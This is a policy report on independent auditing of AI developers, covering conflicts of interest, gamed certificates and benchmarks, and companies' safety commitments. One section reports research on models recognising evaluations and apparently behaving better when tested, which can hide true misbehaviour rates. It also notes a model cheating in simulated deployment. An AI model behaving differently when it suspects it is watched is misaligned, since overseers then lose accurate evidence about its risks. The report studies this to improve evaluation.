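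The financial reforms that followed these failures left the main conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted consulting by auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

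Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors subject to inspection by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than auditors whose governments blocked inspections. Yet in 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they examined. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

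Rating agencies agreed in 2008 to charge for their work upfront, so an issuer could no longer avoid paying by rejecting an unwelcome rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan similar to the Gujarat scheme, in which a board would assign agencies to certain securities. The final law required a study first, and regulators never adopted the plan.

In aviation, a 2020 law limited self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. European and other regulators stopped automatically accepting the FAA's judgement. These are improvements, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not refitted its bolts. Investigators again criticised the FAA's oversight.

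### Who evaluates AI developers in 2026

Few organisations can do this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

| Evaluator | Main funding | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Employee-like access at Anthropic; one large training run in its first assessment at OpenAI | Publishes its own reports, often after the developer has reviewed or redacted them |
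| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | Selected models, training data, records and staff at OpenAI | Two public reports planned, with limits on confidential evidence |
| AVERI | Donations | Mainly studies and promotes audits | Publishes its own research |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government, £66 million a year | Testing by agreement with developers | More than most governments, but still limited |
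| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government, with a much smaller budget | Testing by agreement with developers | Limited |
| Commercial firms, such as Accenture and Goodfire | Clients and investors | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

METR's policy in 2025 was to take no payment from developers for evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes much of the pressure that corrupted the Gujarat audits. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's research-automation report in May also suggests it is willing to annoy a developer. But it still depends on developers for access. Donations can also create conflicts of interest, because some large donors to AI safety work have invested in developers. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

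AVERI's donors have a stake in its work too. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including money from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company, which runs AIUC-1. The company would gain if audits became routine. The employees may want their employers to face more scrutiny, but many probably own shares in them. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the tension between AVERI's closeness to the industry and its independence. People who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems, but they may find it harder to accuse former colleagues.

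Shared beliefs can raise similar doubts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has long funded work on AI risk. These ties could make an evaluator too ready to see danger, or too lenient towards a developer whose staff share its outlook. They are a good reason to use evaluators with different backgrounds, though they do not make any particular finding wrong.

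Commercial firms have more familiar conflicts of interest. Anthropic is working on evaluations with Accenture, a large consulting firm, as well as with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate or own equity in it. But in December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude and the firm would sell services based on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without this business, but its team that sells Claude would not welcome a damning report from the team that evaluates it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

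Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is another of OpenAI's four assessors. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust OpenAI.

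Governments don't need developers' fees, but they have other reasons to stay friendly with developers. They buy AI, want AI companies to invest in their countries, and worry about falling behind rivals. A change of government can also change what a government institute looks for, or whether it may publish.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. It also says developers should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. The Forum's founding members include METR and AVERI, so the field is largely writing its own standard. Still, these conditions are stricter than anything in the White House Accord, and Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition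 on other business.

Desai complains that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence, the assessors' qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but her description of the gap is correct. She also argues that a firm that helped design a company's controls should face scrutiny if it then assesses them. This is a fair criticism of AIUC-1, a scheme for which Schellman is an approved auditor, because the company that runs the tests also helps clients fix gaps beforehand.

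### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The auditor fears losing its fee | Low for large developers | The developer may still control access |
| Random assignment | The developer shops for a lenient auditor | Little money, but each new auditor needs time to learn the company | Needs several capable auditors |
| Cooling-off periods | The auditor hopes for a job at the developer, or has just left one | Fewer available specialists | Does not affect fees |
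| Accreditation | The auditor is incompetent | Training, examinations and slower entry for new auditors | A qualified auditor can still have bad incentives |
| Auditor liability | The auditor is careless | Insurance and higher fees | Small auditors may refuse the riskiest work |
| Public oversight | Nobody notices poor audits | Permanent expert staff | Industry or politicians may capture the overseer |

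Pooled funding is affordable. At roughly $1 million for a three-month audit, auditing six developers twice a year would cost about $12 million. Having a second team repeat one audit in five would add about $2.4 million, bringing the annual total to about $14.4 million, or $2.4 million per developer. In finance, a levy on public companies and brokers already pays for most of the PCAOB's budget of about $400 million.

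Pooling works better with random assignment, because if the developer can still choose its auditor, a lenient one will get more work from the pool. With fixed terms and random assignment, the auditor in the earlier example would no longer stand to lose $10 million by being honest, so even a small chance of detection would be a useful deterrent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as it would at a frontier developer. The auditor would also need a legal right of access, because otherwise the developer could punish it by withholding records.

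Accreditation and cooling-off periods are easier to introduce but would achieve less on their own. Andersen was licensed and Gujarat's auditors were certified, yet both produced unreliable audits. Long cooling-off periods would also exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no direct equity in the developer.

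Auditors' liability needs a limit. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million from an audit and faces a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion claim if it misses something. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it would refuse the job. Capping liability at ten times the fee would cut the expected loss to $10,000 and still punish serious negligence. Auditors also need protection from developers that sue them over honest criticism.

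The other remedies would need public oversight, because someone has to run the pool, assign the auditors and repeat some of their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB, with diverse funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint its members, so that no single government controlled it. It would take years to set up. In the meantime, developers could let an outside body choose from a list of qualified evaluators and publish the full terms of each engagement. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were still choosing their own evaluators.

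## How trust signals are gamed or misread

A favourable report from an honest, independent auditor can still mislead people. Careless developers may have found a way to get the same report as careful ones, or readers may think it means more than the auditor intended. Certificates, ratings and test scores have the same two weaknesses, which get worse as more money depends on the result.

### When a signal is informative

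In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal can separate good sellers from bad ones. His example was education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree may be worth the effort only for the able. Employers can then rely on the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. For AI developers, the condition is:

cost to a trustworthy developer < reward < cost to an untrustworthy developer

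Suppose a developer gains $100 million in extra business if buyers trust it. A demanding audit costs a careful developer $20 million, but a careless one would have to spend $150 million hiding the tests it skipped, so only the careful developer will ask for the audit. If the auditors become lenient and the careless developer can pass for $60 million, both will ask for it, and buyers can no longer use the audit report to tell them apart.

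The signal also fails if the reward rises to $200 million and the audit gets no stricter, because the careless developer then profits from hiding the tests it skipped. So the more customers, insurers and governments reward a certificate, the harder it has to be to fake. Ideally, running the tests would cost the careless developer less than hiding that it had skipped them.

Published policies mostly fail Spence's condition, because a careless company can write a safety framework about as easily as a careful company can. A framework is more informative where the law punishes a company for ignoring it, as in California, but a $1 million fine adds little to the cost of lying.

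A delayed release doesn't by itself show that a developer is careful. Careful and careless developers alike lose sales during a delay, and a delay costs least when the product wasn't ready anyway. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because of the risk of misuse, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Outsiders learn more from a delay if they can also see the bad test result that led to it.

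External audits can meet the condition if they go deep enough to make concealment difficult and the developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor. Legal commitments probably meet it best. Suppose a developer promises to pay its customers $500 million if it is found to have skipped a particular safety test. A developer that skipped the test, with a 30% chance of detection, expects to lose $150 million. One that ran it, with a 2% chance of a mistaken finding against it, expects to lose $10 million. If the promise is worth $100 million to the developer, only the honest one gains by making it. But the promise has to be precise enough for a court to enforce, and the developer has to be able to pay.

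### How a certificate loses its value

Suppose 40 out of 100 developers are trustworthy. At first, a certifier passes 90% of the trustworthy developers and 30% of the others. Then the others learn what the certifier looks for, and 80% of them pass. Finally, half of the trustworthy developers stop applying, perhaps because they think the certificate is no longer worth the fee.

| Stage | Trustworthy developers with a certificate | Other developers with a certificate | Chance that a certified developer is trustworthy | Chance that an uncertified developer is trustworthy |
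|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 36 | 18 | 67% | 9% |
| After gaming | 36 | 48 | 43% | 25% |
| After half the trustworthy stop applying | 18 | 48 | 27% | 65% |

Once developers game the certificate, a buyer learns almost nothing from it, since 40% of all developers are trustworthy anyway. By the last stage, developers without the certificate are much more likely to be trustworthy than those with it.

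In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited websites, gave each one a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and checked downloads for spyware. Of the 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the roughly half a million without one. The gap remained after Edelman accounted for each site's popularity and type.

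The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites that had it in January 2006 were. These figures assume that the sites' conduct hadn't changed, because Edelman had no data on their behavior in earlier years. Early members included respectable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and their reputation made the seal attractive to less trustworthy ones. Buyers should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, but Edelman points out that it can last for years if some buyers learn slowly or not at all.

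TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site had to make changes before it got the seal. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still be uninformative, because that depends on which applicants failed. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules mostly did not cover. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

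BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. It required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and checked applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although that is too few sites to be sure that its seal was informative. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

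### Doing well only on the test

Volkswagen is the standard example of a company that gamed a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

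Regulators had tested the cars in a laboratory with a fixed, published routine, which made results easy to compare but meant manufacturers knew exactly what to prepare for. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them. The European Union has required road tests for new types of car since 2017. Traffic and weather make road results less consistent, so the rules at first allowed cars to emit about twice as much on the road as in the laboratory.

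AI developers can get a misleading score without any such deception, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions in private and could choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

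If all 27 versions were equally good and random error gave their scores a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any company may test several versions, and it thinks helping developers find their best one is a good use of a benchmark. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain disappears as new users vote. That is a reasonable defence of the long-run rankings, but a company benefits most from a high score in the first days after a launch, while new votes are still few.

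Meta also submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it did not release, which took second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model, which was much less expressive. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

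Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena (2025), as the operator was then known, adopted a milder policy that May. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score is provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. Companies may still privately test as many versions as the system can handle.

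The leaderboard measures popularity, but a developer could choose among safety results in the same way. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. They also want developers to promise not to look at auditors' test questions or train on them without permission. These rules would make it harder to pick a flattering result, but they would not stop a developer from running private tests first and inviting the auditor only when it expects to pass. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for anyone else to judge whether they were good.

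### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) were highly correlated with their general capability. A developer can therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. The progress may be real, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but the score is poor evidence that the developer takes more care than its rivals.

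Some scoring rules can rank a program that gives the same answer every time above models that have some ability at the task. The R-Judge benchmark asks models to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, be right 52.7% of the time and score 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this score was higher than those of five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally would give the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

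Wang and colleagues also found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. The harmful-task test gives a better safety score to a model that completes less of a task, whether it refuses or fails, so a weak model can look safe because it is unable to do the task.

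Even the scoring method can change a benchmark's result. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on five popular benchmarks and scored each answer with all five benchmarks' methods. For one set of questions, 97% of the answers counted as unsafe under the benchmark's own method, but only about 12% did under another. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but those in the middle moved a lot, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13.

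A developer in the middle could therefore improve its apparent position by choosing a different benchmark, without misreporting anything. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want safety claims tied more closely to the questions and scoring methods behind them. This would help specialists, but most customers won't know which scoring method is the strict one. Better reporting also doesn't broaden what a benchmark tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test a single isolated exchange, although many people now use models as agents that work through long tasks.

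### Models that recognise tests

AI models can often recognise a test even though nobody designed them to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's other models in the study.

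This experiment measured what models can do when asked. It does not show that they think about tests unprompted or behave differently because of it. Anthropic has some evidence that they do. When it suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other results changed little. But suspecting a test may also be part of how the model spots misuse in general. If so, the suppression made misuse harder for it to spot, and the original test results were less misleading than they seem.

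Test awareness can distort an estimate of risk. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will see it misbehave in 2% of tests, one fifth of the true rate, and running more of the same tests will make them more confident in the wrong figure. Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model may act more recklessly if it thinks it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences.

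Evaluators sometimes decline to draw a conclusion when a model seems to know it is being tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that Apollo declined to issue an assessment. This was more honest than reporting a pass, but it left outsiders without an answer. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) recommended a deeper investigation of test awareness.

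Developers can also check how artificial their tests seem to a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests designed to talk Beam out of its safeguards, where suspicion may be useful. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of such remarks is only weak evidence that the tests seemed real. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the developer measured.

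The most promising response is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a newer model write the next reply in users' past conversations with an earlier model. They compared how often the newer model misbehaved in these simulations with how often it did after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in all. The models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulations as in real use.

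When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses. Its estimates of exact rates were less accurate. For example, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit one kind of cheating 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was about 35. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one.

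Ordinary conversations also rarely contain requests that could lead to a catastrophe, so developers still need artificial tests for those. The best data belong to the developer, but Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still informative predictions, so outside evaluators could use the method without access to private conversations.

### Narrow findings and broad conclusions

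People can misread a signal even when nobody has gamed it. Edelman notes that users seemed to treat privacy seals as general signs of good business practice. Similarly, a customer who sees that a developer has passed a data security audit may assume that someone has also checked whether its models are dangerous.

The word "audit" encourages readers to expect a more formal check than many AI audits provide. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of complete AI systems. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Most of the documents were proposals rather than finished audits, so practice may improve as the field matures.

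An audit can also reach a favourable conclusion without defining what result would be unfavourable. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined audits of software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. In one audit, the software wrongly reported up to 1.3% of non-matches as matches and missed up to 16% of true matches, yet the report concluded that it performed "as expected". None of the audit reports discussed what the laboratories' customers needed, though a defendant might consider a 1.3% chance of a false match far too high.

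Brundage and colleagues propose a standard report for AI audits that lists the risks the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, and the auditor's conclusions and reservations. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This would help a careful reader, but the company might still advertise only that it was "audited". A certifier could withdraw its mark from companies that do this if it were willing to lose their fees. TRUSTe reported withdrawing only two certificates in its first ten years.

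### The expectations gap

Accountants have worried about a similar misunderstanding since the 1970s. Many people think a clean audit means a company is free of fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no large misstatements, whether from fraud or error. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap.

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the idea to AI. An auditor may sometimes be able to check only a company's internal controls, such as who approves a release, while the public expects assurance that the AI service always works correctly and is safe. After an accident, people might conclude that the auditor lied or was incompetent, even if every statement in the audit report was true.

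One remedy is for auditors to explain their work more fully. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have had to describe the most difficult judgements they made. Britain introduced longer audit reports earlier, but the accounting scholars Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson found that investors there hardly reacted to them, largely because companies had already disclosed most of the risks. AI developers disclose much less, so longer audit reports might be more useful in their case.

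The other remedy is for auditors to do more of what the public expects. The higher AI Assurance Levels would require this, at much greater cost. But no auditor could promise that a model will never cause harm, so part of the gap would remain.

### Old reports and changed systems

An accurate report becomes misleading if people apply it to a later version of the product. A developer may keep displaying a certificate for a model it has since replaced, and even certifiers can fail to check whether a certificate still applies. In 2014, TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

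Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification", in which the certifier would suspend or downgrade a system's certificate after any important change until someone had reviewed the change. Aviation and information security already have similar rules. A buyer could then look up the certificate's current status instead of relying on an old document.

It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should suspend its certificate. There is no agreed threshold, and a small adjustment can have effects that appear only gradually. If every update suspended the certificate, it would rarely be valid and buyers would stop checking it. But a developer could remove a safeguard from an existing model and keep its certificate if only a new model triggered suspension. The certifier also relies on the developer to announce changes, unless it can monitor the system directly.

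### When candour looks like danger

Readers may also punish developers for being frank. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A reader who looked only at the labels might conclude that Anthropic's models were more dangerous than those of a company that had never published an estimate, even though that company might not have assessed the risk.

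Publishing small corrections can make a developer look less reliable than one that never rechecks its results and so has nothing to correct. Anthropic, for example, lowered two published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on a web-research test by about a quarter of a percentage point each, after an improved check found more cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think independent certification would help, because a certifier could ask every company the same questions and verify the answers. A rating agency could go further and treat a missing answer as a bad one, so that silence would no longer look better than an admitted flaw. But some developers have good reasons to keep certain answers secret, and small ones may lack the staff to answer a long questionnaire. The agency would also have to account for how hard each developer had looked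 for flaws, or the one that had run the fewest tests could still get the best rating.

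## Whether developers have kept their promises, and what breaches cost them

Since 2023, AI developers have made many public promises about safety, and outsiders can now compare some of them with what the companies did. Researchers who graded the companies' records found large differences between them, and found that many promises are too vague to check.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised to look for flaws in their models by attacking them, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and use AI to help address major problems such as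 climate change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about what each company had done. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the answers, then settled the rest with their co-authors.

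| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

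A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. Other scores are too generous. Companies whose models produced no sound or images still got full marks for labelling them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies may have been doing many of these things anyway.

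Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the commitments, which were often vague and came with no monitoring. They want companies to report publicly, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they have done to keep it.

### The Seoul commitments on safety frameworks

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each signatory was to decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable and how it would respond if a model reached that level. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies were to publish frameworks setting this out before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024).

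Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework months after the deadline. This kind of breach is the easiest to establish because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that did exist against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other eleven could have scored 54%, so competitors had already filled many of the gaps.

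These scores measure the content of companies' written frameworks, not whether the companies followed them. A company that fully followed a modest framework would score below one that ignored an ambitious framework. The criteria also go well beyond the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises.

The wording of the frameworks is more worrying than the scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. If a company promises to act when a risk becomes "severe" but never defines the word, it can decide what counts as severe after seeing the test results.

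### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they write. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, and a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to governance.

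| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI averaged 2.28 and would have kept its C+ with a 2.3. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its conduct had stayed the same.

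The index grades companies on what its experts thought responsible, so it is not strictly a test of whether the companies kept their promises. Companies score better on one indicator if they endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute could not verify what companies reported and had to assume it was true. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey.

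The index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, a change anyone can check by comparing documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

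### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge was the best known of the four. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

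Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, was firmer. Anthropic presented it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. One set of safeguards, ASL-3, covered misuse for weapons and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic wrote that if a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that security.

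A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones, provided that it admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic's board could also change the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

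| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the safeguards are not ready? | Anthropic uses temporary measures, or else pauses training or withdraws the model | Anthropic publishes a report on the risk and explains its decision |
| Who needs stronger security for future models? | Anthropic | The whole industry, as a recommendation |
| What if competitors are careless? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards |

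Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In one, it has a clear lead over every competitor. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are controlling the risk, and it needs time to do the same.

The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had reached a danger threshold, that governments had moved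 slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

These are serious reasons, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. It had hoped that by the time it had to keep its more demanding promises, other companies and governments would have made similar ones.

The timing also looks suspicious. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this was getting harder to rule out. The old policy required Anthropic to explain, for any model that could do this, how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped both the threshold and that requirement. Anthropic had published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that covered some of what such an explanation would have, so readers may have lost little information at the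 time.

Outsiders disagreed about how bad the change was. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. One Future of Life Institute reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund started out critical but became more favourable. They point out that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional, although Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models used only internally, and note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not have kept. But they worry that Anthropic still largely assesses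 its own work and that competitors will use the change as an excuse.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and announced the change openly, so the change is hard to call a breach in the narrow sense. The more general problem is that a company can rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $5 billion, breaking the promise openly would cost it $8 billion in lost trust, and rewriting the promise beforehand would cost $1 billion. The developer would pause if it could only keep or break the promise, but it can save $4 billion by rewriting it.

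Developers could make it harder to rewrite their policies by agreeing that the policy in force when they start to train a model will apply to that model until its release. They could also let an outside body veto any change that weakens a policy. Both measures would sometimes lock a developer into a bad rule, and a developer that expected this might promise less.

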